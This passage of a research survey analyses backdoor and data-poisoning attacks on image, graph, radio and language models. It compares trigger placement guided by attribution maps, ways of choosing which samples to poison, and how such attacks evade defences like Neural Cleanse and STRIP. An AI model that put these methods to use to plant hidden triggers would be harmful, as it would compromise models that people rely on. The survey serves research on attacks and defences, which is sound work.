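A fair test would change only the trigger's position and keep the trigger itself, the poisoning rate and the poisoned samples fixed. Few papers do this. *BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) comes closest, and it reports the largest gain.

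The setting is vertical federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together and each holds different features of the same examples. In the main image experiments, every picture is cut down the middle. The attacker holds one half, an honest participant holds the other, and a server holds the labels. The attacker cannot see or change the labels, so it must first estimate them using a small labelled set from elsewhere.

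The attacker then trains a local classifier as a surrogate for the server's part of the model. The attacker uses this classifier's gradients to find the most sensitive 5 × 5 window in each image of a source class, such as airplanes, and puts the trigger there. Finally, the attacker alters some images of the target class, such as automobiles, so that the model represents them much like the triggered airplanes.

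On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the target class poisoned, the ASR averaged 85% over five attempts with the saliency map and 62% with random positions. Clean accuracy was 77% and 78%, respectively. Enlarging the trigger from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 pixels raised the ASR by only six points. With the map, poisoning 1% of the class gave an ASR of 61%, about the same as random positions gave with ten times as much poisoning.

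Sensitivity seems a better explanation than covering, since the trigger covers only about 5% of the attacker's half of the picture. But the comparison uses one dataset and doesn't test a fixed corner position, which an attacker without a map would probably use.

Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, found much smaller gains. A lane detector predicts which lanes exist and where they run, so an attacker can try to make lanes disappear, rotate or shift sideways. Liao and colleagues compute a separate gradient map for each aim, using the loss for lane existence to make lanes disappear and the loss for lane position to move them. They restrict the search to the road surface and choose the most sensitive of roughly 100 to 400 candidate patches. An image generator then paints mud or a traffic cone there.

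The comparison with random placement used CULane, a set of road scenes, with the mud trigger and 10% of the training set poisoned. LaneATT and RESA are lane detectors. The success rate is the share of lanes that vanished in the attack that removes lanes, and the share of lane points that landed where the attacker wanted in the other two attacks.

| Attack | LaneATT, random | LaneATT, map | RESA, random | RESA, map |
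|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disappearance | 81.0% | 81.7% | 74.2% | 78.2% |
| Rotation | 70.2% | 73.5% | 58.3% | 65.2% |
| Sideways shift | 68.5% | 74.2% | 69.4% | 76.9% |

Using the map helped in all six cases, by 0.7 to 7.5 points. Even here the trigger varies slightly from place to place, because the generator blends the mud into its surroundings.

These gains assume that the attacker knows which detector the victim will use. When Liao and colleagues used LaneATT's map to attack RESA, the sideways shift succeeded 71.5% of the time. The rate was 76.9% with RESA's own map and 69.4% with random placement, so LaneATT's map provided a bit more than a quarter of the already modest gain from RESA's own map. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that positions may transfer less well than the malware triggers did.

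### How much comes from covering the object?

In *Let's Focus*, Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues (2024) aimed to place the trigger over the part of the image that the model relies on. They studied federated transfer learning, in which a server trains a network on public images and freezes the layers that extract features. The participants then train only the final layers on their own data. An ordinary trigger works poorly here because the frozen layers never learned to respond to it. A plain square reached an ASR of 17.6% on CIFAR-10 and 5.4% on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs.

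The attack selects a region by thresholding a Grad-CAM map and fills it with a pattern. It optimises the pattern until triggered images, labelled as the target class, produce nearly the same gradients in the model as real images of that class. In effect, the trigger replaces the original object with compressed features of the target class. Three of the ten participants were malicious in the main experiments.

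To find out which part of the attack mattered, they also tested an optimised patch in a fixed corner, with and without random noise over the image's most important features. CINIC-10 is a larger set of photographs in ten classes, and SVHN contains images of house numbers.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 32.3% | 22.3% | 7.8% | 18.9% |
| Corner patch, main features hidden | 40.0% | 26.7% | 23.4% | 33.3% |
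| Full attack | 91.1% | 73.3% | 72.1% | 86.5% |

Hiding the main features raised the ASR by 4 to 16 points, so covering them helps but isn't enough. Moving to the full attack added another 47 to 53 points. That gain may not be due to position alone, because the full attack also replaces the square patch with a region whose size and shape depend on the map. Size matters a lot in this attack, and the ASR dropped when a high threshold left only a small region. A fair comparison would put a trigger of the same size and shape over an unimportant part of the image.

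It is also unclear how much the attack's success depends on poisoning. On three of the four datasets, the ASR barely changed as the share of malicious participants rose from 10% to 50%. With one malicious participant among 100, it was still above 60% on every dataset. A backdoor learned from poisoned samples should depend more on how many there are. Arazzi and colleagues attribute the result to the attack's reliance on the frozen layers, but one would expect the same result from a patch that fools a clean model, like the combined malware triggers. Testing the trigger on an unpoisoned model would settle this.

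That test exists for XSub, an attack that began as a way to make adversarial examples. Vu, Lai and Nguyen (2024), in *XSUB*, use SHAP to rank the pixels of an image by importance. From another class they choose a "golden" image, the one containing the pixel with the highest SHAP value for that class. They then swap the most important pixels by rank: the top pixel of the original takes the value of the golden image's top pixel, and so on for $K$ pixels. In their notation,

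$$x' = x - \alpha\,\delta_{x,K} + \beta\,\delta_{G,K}$$

where $\delta_{x,K}$ and $\delta_{G,K}$ contain the $K$ most important pixel values of the original and the golden image, with zeros elsewhere. Setting $\alpha = \beta = 1$ gives a plain swap, and higher values exaggerate it.

Against a clean CIFAR-10 model, changing one pixel succeeded 10.3% of the time with $\alpha = 1$ and up to 79.6% of the time with $\alpha = 100$. The strength of the change therefore made a large difference, even at a position SHAP had chosen. Multiplying a pixel's value by 100 takes it far outside the normal range unless the program clips it.

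Vu and colleagues then turned this into a backdoor attack by poisoning 10% of the training set. Success fell to 75.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, success fell from about 80% to 75.3%. The poisoning thus seems to have made the model worse without improving the attack. The attack also has no single target class and counts any wrong label as a success, so it isn't a backdoor in the usual sense. We can't tell how much SHAP helped, because the experiment didn't include a comparison against randomly chosen pixels.

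### Time windows in radio signals

Radio signals share a common time axis, so a trigger can go in the same position in all of them. Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*, attacked models that identify how a radio transmitter encodes its data. They divided each 640-sample stretch of signal into 10 or 20 time windows and estimated a SHAP value for each window by replacing windows with pieces of other signals and recording how the target class's score changed. They averaged these values over many signals and put the trigger in the window with the highest average. They used attribution only to choose the trigger's position; the trigger is a pattern typical of that window in the target class.

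The table compares the attack with two earlier ones on a convolutional network. One of the earlier attacks poisons random locations in the signal. At −16 dB the noise is about 40 times as strong as the signal, and at 16 dB the reverse is true.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Random-location attack | Second earlier attack | SHAP-guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| −16 dB | 22.7% | 41.4% | 68.7% |
| −4 dB | 39.3% | 46.9% | 70.6% |
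| 8 dB | 65.1% | 78.2% | 79.4% |
| 16 dB | 73.6% | 80.5% | 80.3% |

The guided attack has a large advantage in heavy noise, but none over the second attack when the signal is clear. Salmi and Bogucka credit the choice of window, arguing that noise masks the other triggers more easily. They may be right, but the three attacks also use different patterns, and the guided attack adds its trigger before transmission, while the earlier ones alter the signal after reception. Testing the guided attack's pattern in the lowest-scoring window would have isolated the effect of position.

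The poisoning rate is also hard to compare with rates elsewhere. Salmi and Bogucka report about 4%, but they divide a window of 20 samples by a signal length of 512, which gives the share of a signal that the trigger occupies rather than the share of training examples that carry it.

### Does the map make an attack harder to notice?

Salmi and Bogucka also tested the guided attack against three defences. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class and flags a class whose trigger is unusually small. It counts a score above 2 as suspicious, and the guided attack scored between 0.92 and 1.13. STRIP mixes each input with others and checks whether the prediction stays unusually stable, but it barely separated triggered signals from clean ones. Activation clustering, which groups training samples by the model's internal responses, had a detection rate of 8.15%.

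The random-location attack also got past Neural Cleanse, with a score of 1.1, and largely past STRIP. Activation clustering detected 29.3% of it. An attacker evidently doesn't need SHAP to get past Neural Cleanse and STRIP, and the difference in activation clustering's results could come from the trigger's pattern.

In images, placing a trigger over the most important region can make it far more conspicuous. Arazzi and colleagues measured how different the triggered images looked from the originals using LPIPS, a perceptual distance. On CIFAR-10, their trigger scored 0.135, compared with 0.0015 for a small square. They reduced the difference by adding a penalty for visible changes, but a trigger that covers the subject of a photograph is still easy to see.

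Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CBV*, nevertheless use Grad-CAM for stealth. They attack vision-language models, which describe pictures or answer questions about them, and make a model output "dog" when a triggered image shows a person. The attack is clean-label, so each poisoned training image keeps its correct caption. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, but the poisoned training images don't contain it. Instead, an image generator redraws part of each one so that its features resemble those of a triggered image.

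The Grad-CAM mask confines the redrawing to the main subject. Guo and colleagues had noticed that earlier clean-label attacks left visible specks in the background, which has little detail to hide them. With the mask, the poisoned images were closer to the originals. LPIPS fell from 26.5 to 23.8 (on a scale of 100), and a measure of structural similarity rose from 0.55 to 0.71.

These figures measure only appearance. Guo and colleagues don't compare the ASR with and without the mask, so the figures don't show whether important regions make a backdoor stronger. They also computed the mask with four surrogate models. The maps differed noticeably, but the ASR for image captions stayed between 82% and 88%, which suggests that the exact region has little effect on the attack's strength.

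### When the least important region works better

Direct comparisons of high-scoring and low-scoring regions come from work on graph neural networks, which classify graphs (networks of connected points, such as molecules) or the individual points within them. In *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (2021), Xu, Xue and Picek used GNNExplainer, which finds the parts of a graph that contribute most to a prediction. They inserted a trigger either at random, in the most important part or in the least important part of each graph, and measured the ASR on two datasets with two models, GIN and GraphSAGE.

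| Dataset and model | Random | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity, GIN | 98.2% | 93.7% | 97.7% |
| Mutagenicity, GraphSAGE | 79.7% | 73.6% | 82.2% |
| Facebook, GIN | 100% | 95.4% | 100% |
| Facebook, GraphSAGE | 64.2% | 67.2% | 69.6% |

Triggers placed in the most important region did worst in three of the four settings. Triggers in the least important region did better than those in the most important region in all four, but not consistently better than randomly placed ones.

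In *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack*, Xu, Abad and Picek (2023) attacked models that classify individual points in a graph. Each point was a scientific publication, linked to others by citations, and its features recorded which words it contained. The trigger changed 5% of the features, and the attacker relabelled the poisoned points, which made up 10% of the training set. Placing the trigger in the least important features gave a higher ASR than placing it in the most important ones in all four settings. In three settings the gap was between 1.3 and 2.0 percentage points, with both strategies above 97%. In the fourth it was 8.6 percentage points (98.7% against 90.1%).

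To explain the larger gap, Xu, Abad and Picek ran GNNExplainer again on the backdoored model. Where the attack failed, the model still relied heavily on the features that carried the trigger, but it gave all those publications their original class. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to recognise both the trigger and the original class at those positions, so the two competed. This fits the case for avoiding important regions. It doesn't refute the idea of covering evidence in images, because a large patch can hide a bird completely, while a trigger in 5% of a publication's features leaves plenty of other evidence in place.

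The broadest evidence for images comes from *SoK*, for which Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained more than 11,000 backdoored models. For square triggers, they varied the size, colour, position and poisoning rate across three datasets and four architectures, and repeated each experiment five times. They placed each trigger in one of the four corners or the middle of the image, and didn't use attribution maps.

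On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, small triggers did worse in the middle of the image, where the subject usually is. Black or white squares there gave an ASR of around 10% on most models, which may mean no working backdoor. When the square's sides were 8% of the image's width and height, position made no noticeable difference. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs, triggers in the middle worked and those in the corners mostly failed. Abad and colleagues suggest that TinyImageNet differs because its subjects are less often centred, and conclude that no position is best in every case.

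Position also interacts with colour. A black square in the corner of an MNIST image does little because the corner is already black, while a white square works. On CIFAR-10, a small green square could work in the middle of the image, where black and white ones failed. Some apparent effects of position may therefore be effects of contrast, and an attribution map of the clean image doesn't measure how well a particular trigger would stand out against it.

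The CIFAR-10 results seem to conflict with *BadVFL*, where triggers in sensitive regions worked much better. One possible reason is that Abad and colleagues changed the labels, so training strongly rewarded the model for detecting the trigger, and a plain background probably made the trigger easier to detect. Naseri and colleagues couldn't change the labels, so their trigger had to change how the model represented the image. The most sensitive window is also not necessarily in the middle of the image.

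### When a corner patch is enough

Attribution guidance can help only where simpler placement leaves room for improvement. On the Facebook graphs, random placement already reached an ASR of 100% with one of the models. The stop-sign attack exceeded 90% with a sticker in a fixed place. An attacker who can relabel samples, poison a fair number of them and use a clearly visible patch has little to gain from an attribution map.

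Making the patch slightly larger may also be easier than finding a better place for it. Abad and colleagues poisoned 1% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set with a black square in the bottom-right corner. Enlarging the square from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the ASR on one model from 40% to more than 90%, and even the larger square covers only about 0.6% of the image. By comparison, switching from random to map-guided placement gained 23 points in *BadVFL* and at most 7.5 in lane detection.

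However, a corner patch works only if the model can learn to respond to it. When Abad and colleagues froze all but the last layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, the ASR was close to zero, and the backdoor began to work only when they trained more of the final layers. The frozen layers caused a similar problem in the experiments by Arazzi and colleagues. Guidance is most likely to help under restrictions like these, or when the attacker cannot change labels and has to keep the trigger small, as in *BadVFL*.

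## Why are some training images worth more to an attacker than others?

An attacker who has a trigger must still choose which training images to put it on. Most attacks use randomly chosen images, which can make them much less effective than they could be. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) poisoned 25 CIFAR-10 images with the trigger from *Narcissus*, a clean-label attack, and varied only which images they used. The attack success rate (ASR) averaged 13.1% with images that are easy to recognise, 56.2% with random ones and 89.7% with hard ones.

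### The trigger as the easier clue

Training changes a model in proportion to its error. With cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use, the upward push on the score $z_t$ of the labelled class is

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_t} = 1 - p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model currently gives that class. Suppose a training image shows a bird in plain view and the model is already 98% sure of the label. The push is 0.02, so the model has almost no reason to learn anything more from this image, including the trigger in its corner. If the bird is half hidden behind a branch and the model gives "bird" only 30%, the push is 0.70, or 35 times as strong. Anything in the picture that helps to predict "bird" gets a share of it. The model could memorise each awkward bird separately, but the trigger is the same in all of them, so a single rule takes care of the whole group.

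This also explains why clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned samples than dirty-label ones. In a dirty-label attack, every poisoned sample is hard. An automobile labelled "bird" has no bird features, only the trigger, so the push stays close to 1 until the model learns the trigger or memorises the picture. In a clean-label attack on random images, most of the poisoned samples are ordinary birds that the model can classify without the trigger, so the attacker has to poison many images to include enough hard ones.

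Turner and colleagues distorted images to make them hard to classify. An attacker who instead selects images that are already hard to classify only has to add the trigger.

### Forgetting events

Xia and colleagues measured how hard each poisoned sample was by recording when the model forgot it. They attacked VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, using a faint blended image as the trigger and changing the labels to "airplane". A forgetting event occurs when the model classifies a poisoned sample $x'$ as the target class $t$ at one step of training and as something else at the next:

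$$f_{\theta_s}(x') = t \quad\text{and}\quad f_{\theta_{s+1}}(x') \neq t$$

With a mixing ratio of 5%, the model never forgot 66.1% of the poisoned samples. It forgot 17.0% once and 16.9% at least twice.

To find out which poisoned samples mattered, Xia and colleagues removed some and retrained the model. Removing them at random lowered the ASR from the start. When they removed the least-forgotten samples first, the ASR barely changed until 40% were gone. It then fell slowly until about 60%, and quickly after that, as they began to run out of samples that the model had never forgotten. The forgettable samples therefore contributed most to the attack, but the others also helped, since the ASR had started to fall before any forgettable sample was removed.

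An attacker can't simply poison the whole dataset once and keep whatever the model forgets most. When Xia and colleagues added more poisoned samples, the number that the model forgot more than once stayed about the same. With so many examples the model learns the trigger quickly, and the differences between samples disappear. They therefore searched with a small pool:

1. Poison a random set of images of the intended size.
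2. Train a surrogate model from scratch and count the forgetting events for each poisoned sample.
3. Discard the half with the fewest.
4. Refill the pool with new random images.
5. Repeat for ten rounds.

As published, the loop ends with a refill, so half of the final set consists of random images that nobody has scored.

On CIFAR-10, this method matched the ASR of random selection with 47% to 75% of the poisoned samples. On ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs, it needed 68% to 74%. The savings look bigger than the gains in ASR, which were only two to five points on CIFAR-10, because ASR rises very slowly above 90%. In one test, the method reached an ASR of 96.6% with a mixing ratio of 1.5%. Replacing the entire pool in every round, which amounts to random selection, required a ratio of 3% to reach 96.3%.

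These savings come from comparing the best of three runs that used selection with the best of 30 that used random images. The two sets of runs took the same computing time, so the comparison is fair to random selection, but it doesn't measure what a typical run would save.

The selected images came disproportionately from classes that resemble the target. When the target was "truck", the largest group was automobiles. To check whether this explained the gain, Xia and colleagues chose random images with the same mix of classes. The ASR didn't improve, so the gain comes from something in the individual images.

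Later tests at low poisoning rates were less favourable to selection by forgetting events. *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) averaged three runs and replaced clean images with poisoned ones, whereas Xia and colleagues had added the poisoned images. With a patch trigger and 0.216% of the whole training set poisoned, selection by forgetting events gave an ASR of 64.7%, compared with 62.6% for random selection. With a blended trigger, its ASR was about five points higher than random selection's at 0.432% and one point lower at 0.108%.

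### Odd images from a single class

Counting forgetting events requires the whole training set, which many attackers won't have. Nguyen and colleagues considered an attacker who supplies only one class, such as a botanist who contributes photographs of a plant that grows in one region. This attacker sees no other classes, knows nothing about the victim's model and can't change labels.

They first trained a surrogate on all of CIFAR-10 and ranked the target-class images by difficulty, measured by how far the surrogate's output was from the correct label. The ASR rose as they poisoned harder images. The single-class attacker can't train this surrogate, so they needed a substitute that works without the other classes.

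Their substitute uses a network that someone else has already trained on a large collection of pictures. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and similar images get similar features. An image far from the rest of its class probably looks unusual. The score is the average cosine distance to the image's $k$ nearest neighbours in the class:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1 - \frac{z \cdot z_i}{\|z\|\,\|z_i\|}\right)$$

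Here $z$ holds the features of $x$, and $z_i$ holds those of its $i$-th neighbour. The attacker poisons the images with the highest scores. This score correlated at only 0.50 with the surrogate's measure of difficulty, so it is a fairly rough substitute.

The table gives the ASR on ResNet18, a common image classifier, with $k = 50$ and 10% of the target class poisoned. That is 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 (1% of the whole set) and 150 in GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs (0.38%).

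| Dataset | Trigger | Random | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | *BadNets* patch | 45.0% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended image | 37.6% | 52.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wavy stripes | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| GTSRB | *BadNets* patch | 5.8% | 10.9% |
| GTSRB | Blended image | 41.5% | 48.0% |
| GTSRB | Wavy stripes | 48.1% | 57.1% |

On CIFAR-10, poisoning well-chosen images worked about as well as poisoning four times as many at random. Poisoning a selected 5% of the class gave the three triggers attack success rates of 86.2%, 44.6% and 76.4%, while poisoning a random 20% gave 78.3%, 44.3% and 78.5%. Clean accuracy was about the same in both cases.

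The patch result is the most striking but the least typical. On VGG19, a different network, the patch already reached an ASR of 78.4% with randomly chosen images, and selecting the images raised it only to 82.6%. The other two triggers gained 18 and 25 points on that network.

The gains on GTSRB are much smaller, and even with selection the patch hardly works. Nguyen and colleagues point out that traffic signs are very different from the photographs used to train the feature network, and that the dataset has more classes and is unbalanced. GTSRB may also have fewer unusual images to select, because pictures of one speed-limit sign differ mainly in lighting, angle and blur, while a class of airplanes can include both jets on a runway and distant planes in the sky.

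### Do selected images get past defences?

Nguyen and colleagues tested the striped trigger on CIFAR-10 against STRIP, which mixes an input with other images and flags it if the prediction stays unusually stable. Clean and triggered inputs gave similar results, so STRIP couldn't separate them. It also failed when they chose the poisoned images at random, so the selection method doesn't explain the failure.

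Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, because the backdoor may be using them. The attack success rate stayed higher with selected images than with random ones throughout the pruning. This is limited evidence that selection makes the backdoor more resistant to pruning, since the success rate was also higher before pruning began.

The same problem affects their tests of four other defences, which are meant to keep the backdoor out during training or remove it afterwards. The table gives the ASR that remained with the patch trigger.

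| Defence | Random | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 16.6% | 68.0% |
| Channel Lipschitz Pruning | 13.1% | 85.8% |
| FT-SAM (fine-tuning) | 31.5% | 74.1% |
| RNP (pruning) | 20.7% | 23.1% |

If these models had the usual 10% of the class poisoned, the undefended ASRs were 45.0% for the random attack and 91.7% for the selected one. Channel Lipschitz Pruning then removed most of the random attack's success but very little of the selected attack's, a difference that the selected attack's higher initial ASR can't explain. RNP, however, removed nearly all of the advantage of selection. Anti-Backdoor Learning looks for training samples that the model learns suspiciously fast, so poisoning images that are slow to learn may evade it, though Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

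Selection had similarly mixed effects on detection. Activation clustering found none of the poisoned samples, whether they were selected or random. A spectral filter caught 58.0% of the selected patch images and 32.8% of the random ones, but it also discarded half of the clean images, so it did little better than chance. IBD-PSC, which screens inputs at test time, detected the patch almost perfectly with both selected and random images. With the blended trigger, selection reduced IBD-PSC's area under the ROC curve from 0.861 to 0.523, which is close to guessing.

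### Hard for which label?

In a clean-label attack, a hard image is one that is atypical of the target class. Gao and colleagues (2023) proposed finding such images by their loss, gradient size, or number of forgetting events, all measured with a surrogate model trained on all the classes.

Nguyen and colleagues compared their method, selection by distance from neighbours, with selection by loss, again poisoning 10% of the class. With the patch, loss gave an ASR of 87.6%, compared with 91.7% for distance. With the stripes, the two methods were level. For the blended trigger, they list 66.5% for their method and 58.2% for loss, but in their main results 66.5% is the figure for poisoning 20% of the class. The figure for 10% is 52.9%, so loss did better. An attacker who can see every class may therefore have some advantage, but not a large one.

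In *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested all three criteria on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the samples poisoned. Forgetting events worked much better than the other two. The faint trigger in the table slightly reduces the number of shades of blue in the image.

| Selection | Patch | Blended | Faint blue trigger |
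|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.2% | 53.4% | 1.4% |
| Loss | 52.7% | 59.4% | 28.0% |
| Gradient size | 52.6% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| Forgetting events | 71.7% | 71.1% | 74.4% |
| Forgetting events and class variety | 82.1% | 84.9% | 82.5% |

The last row shows their own method, which records which wrong class the model switches to each time it forgets an image and gives less weight to the most common confusions. A bird that the model mistakes for many different things then scores higher than one it always mistakes for an airplane. They tried four versions of the weighting, and the row shows the best for each trigger. For the patch, one of the others did worse than plain forgetting events (68.7%), so an attacker who had to choose one version in advance might gain less.

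The faint trigger was useless when added to random training images but worked three quarters of the time when added to forgettable ones. This would make sense if the model relies on the strongest clue in each image, because it would then learn a faint trigger only when the other clues are even weaker. Wu, Sun and colleagues also choose images in which the trigger is harder to notice, for instance by putting a black patch on pictures that are already dark in that spot. They concentrate the trigger's strength in the blue channel, where people are less likely to see it.

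In a dirty-label attack, "hard" means almost the opposite. The image keeps its content and gets a false label, so an unmistakable automobile makes a harder "bird" than a blurry one does. The learnable method of Zhu and colleagues looks for such images directly. It ranks each candidate $x$ by

$$\ell(f(\tilde{x}), t) - \ell(f(x), y)$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the image with the trigger, $t$ is the target class and $y$ is the true one. The score is highest when the surrogate strongly resists the false label and finds the true one easy. The method alternates between choosing the highest-scoring images and training the surrogate on them for one pass through the data, which makes the current choices easier and forces it to look for others. With the patch at 0.216% of the whole set, it raised the ASR from 62.6% to 76.4%. With the blended trigger at 0.864%, the gain was from 89.5% to 97.5%.

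A simpler score, from Wu, Han and colleagues, in *Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2023), is the distance between the surrogate's output for the triggered image and a vector $e_t$ that has a 1 for the target class and 0 for every other class:

$$\mathrm{RD}(x') = \left\|f(x') - e_t\right\|_2$$

They used this score in the same filtering and refilling loop as Xia and colleagues. It performed about as well as forgetting events at higher poisoning rates and better at very low ones. Wu, Han and colleagues suspect that forgetting events are too coarse when few samples are poisoned, because the counts are whole numbers and many samples tie.

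If the surrogate trains for more than about 15 passes before the samples are scored, choosing samples by this score works worse than choosing them at random. By then the model has fitted the most influential poisoned samples, so their distance to the target is small and they score too low to be selected.

These criteria favour different images. Xia and colleagues' method tended to select automobiles when the target was "truck", which suggests that it favours images near the boundary between the two classes, while the distance score is designed to select images far from the target. Zhu and colleagues also report that their method's samples had fewer forgetting events than those from Xia and colleagues' method. Forgetting events probably measure how unstable a prediction is, which overlaps with difficulty but isn't identical to it.

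### Too many of the same image

All of these scores rate each image separately, so the highest-scoring images may resemble one another. If ten of them show the same kind of red car from the same angle, the tenth adds very little to what the model learns from the first nine.

*A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) scores each image by how similar its features are before and after the trigger is added. The rationale is that when the two versions are nearly identical but have different labels, the model has to rely on the trigger to tell them apart, so images with high similarity should be more valuable to the attacker. Choosing 500 images at random from the 5,000 with the highest similarity did better than choosing 500 at random from the whole set. However, the 500 with the highest similarity did worse than 500 random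 images, and the 500 with the lowest similarity did worse still. The score was useful for ruling out bad images, but the attacker still needed variety among those that remained.

Zhu and colleagues found something similar with a method that takes the same proportion of images from every class except the target. When they let it take images from any class in any proportion, the attack success rate with the patch fell from 80.6% to 71.5%.

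Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Matters*, dispense with difficulty altogether. They take the features of every image outside the target class, divide the images into as many clusters as there are samples to poison, and choose the image closest to the centre of each cluster. The aim is a set $S$ in which every candidate has a close representative, which means a low value of

$$\Delta(S) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C}\min_{s \in S}\|h_i - h_s\|^2$$

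where $C$ is the set of candidates and $h_i$ holds the features of image $i$. The table compares seven selectors on CIFAR-10, with only 20 images poisoned (0.04% of the whole set) and the labels changed. Each ASR is an average over five runs. The influence-based method belongs to training-data attribution, and high-frequency energy measures how much fine detail an image contains.

| Selector | Patch | Blended | Selection time |
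|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.2% | 87.3% | under 1 s |
| Forgetting events | 86.1% | 88.4% | 3,542 s |
| Distance to target | 91.1% | 92.8% | 354 s |
| Similarity with and without trigger | 85.7% | 93.7% | 43 s |
| High-frequency energy | 84.3% | 88.5% | 2 s |
| Influence-based | 86.2% | 89.4% | 2,828 s |
| Feature coverage | 98.3% | 96.4% | 21 s |

Coverage also ranked first on the two other datasets Yang and colleagues tried. Choosing random images with the same mix of classes lowered the ASR by 11 points with the patch, and choosing a random image from each cluster instead of the central one lowered it by 7, so spreading the choices across clusters and choosing typical images both seem to help. The ASR fell to about 51% when they used a different clustering rule, which gives some of its 20 places to outliers so that even the most isolated images have a representative nearby.

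This seems to contradict *Wicked Oddities*, where the attacker wanted outliers. The difference is probably due to the labels. Changing the label already makes every poisoned sample hard, so a dirty-label attacker can use typical images and gains more from showing the trigger on many kinds of picture, as it will appear at test time. Most of a clean-label attacker's images are too easy, so the attacker has to look for the odd ones. Yang and colleagues tested only dirty-label attacks, so it isn't known whether coverage would also help among the hard images of a single class.

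The most direct evidence that the whole set matters comes from language models. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, fine-tuned a model from the Llama family with different sets of poisoned examples, keeping the trigger and the number of examples fixed. Across three backdoors, the ASR ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the set. They describe the success of a set $S$ as

$$R(S) = c + \sum_{i \in S} a_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} b_{ij} + \cdots$$

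Here $a_i$ is what example $i$ contributes by itself, and $b_{ij}$ is the extra gain or loss from having both $i$ and $j$ in the set. A score for single examples can estimate only the $a_i$. If two near-duplicates would add 10 points each alone but only 12 together, $b_{ij}$ is −8, and a ranking of single examples doesn't account for it.

Testing every set is impossible because there are about $10^{21}$ ways to choose nine examples out of 900. Muhamed and colleagues instead trained a small model on a few hundred test runs to predict how well a set would do, used it to rank millions of sets, and tested the most promising. This beat the best influence scores by 30 points on average. Nobody seems to have tried this on images, where the gains could be different.

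### What the attacker needs to know

Access to the data probably limits an attacker more than computing time does. Methods that train a surrogate on the victim's task generally need images and labels from every class, and coverage needs the images outside the target class. Some of these methods also need a lot of computing. Forgetting events require ten full training runs, which for Wu, Han and colleagues meant 300 passes through CIFAR-10, compared with 60 for their distance score. On Tiny-ImageNet, forgetting events took Yang and colleagues more than five hours, and coverage took 47 seconds, but even five hours is not much of an obstacle to a determined attacker.

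Only the single-class method works for an attacker who can see only the data they contribute, and it still helps when they see just part of the target class. When the attacker could see a fifth of the class and put the striped trigger on 5% of the class, choosing images with this method gave an attack success rate of 68.9%, compared with 45.3% for images chosen at random.

The chosen images also have to work against a model the attacker has never seen. Li and colleagues found that selecting images by forgetting events was somewhat less effective when the victim used a different network, optimiser or way of cropping and rotating the training images. But it still beat random selection in every combination in the main CIFAR-10 results, with 0.5% or 1% of the whole set poisoned. With a blended trigger and a VGG-16 victim, the same network as the surrogate, forgetting events averaged 92.7% and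 the similarity method 89.1%. On the two other networks, the methods were within a percentage point of each other. Combining them usually worked better than using either alone.

The selected images seem to transfer somewhat less well to transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. The coverage method's ASR fell from 98.3% on ResNet-18 to 89.7% on a small transformer. On a larger transformer, the images Nguyen and colleagues selected raised the patch trigger's ASR from 11.3% with random selection to 47.2%, about half of what the same method achieved on ResNet-18.

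The gain also depends heavily on the rest of the attack. Yang and colleagues' random baseline exceeded 80% with 20 patched images. Zhu and colleagues' patch, on 27 images of the same dataset, stayed below 1% with every selector they tried, because there was too little poison and the trigger was too weak for the choice of images to matter.

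## Can attributions find the images most worth poisoning?

A difficulty score shows that an image is hard for a model, but not why. Attribution could in principle be more specific by estimating how much one poisoned image would strengthen the backdoor.

### From a map of pixels to one score per image

A map gives every pixel a score, but ranking images takes one number per image. The obvious solution is to add up the map. For a method with the completeness property, such as Integrated Gradients, this turns out to be pointless:

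$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f_c(x) - f_c(x')$$

If every image has the same black baseline $x'$, the last term is constant, so ranking the images of one class by total attribution gives the same order as ranking them by the model's output for that class, which doesn't require an attribution map. A map can add information only through how its scores are distributed, such as how much of the total lies under the trigger or how tightly the scores cluster.

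*SPSS* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to choose images by salience. It poisons "diverse samples with salient features". On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-10, the method needed fewer poisoned images than random selection to reach a given attack success rate (ASR), and less computation than earlier selection methods. The size of the saving is ambiguous, because *SPSS* reports that the number of images "can be minimized by 38.44% of that under random selection approach". If random selection needs 500 images, the method could need 308 (a reduction by 38.44%) or 192 (a reduction to 38.44%).

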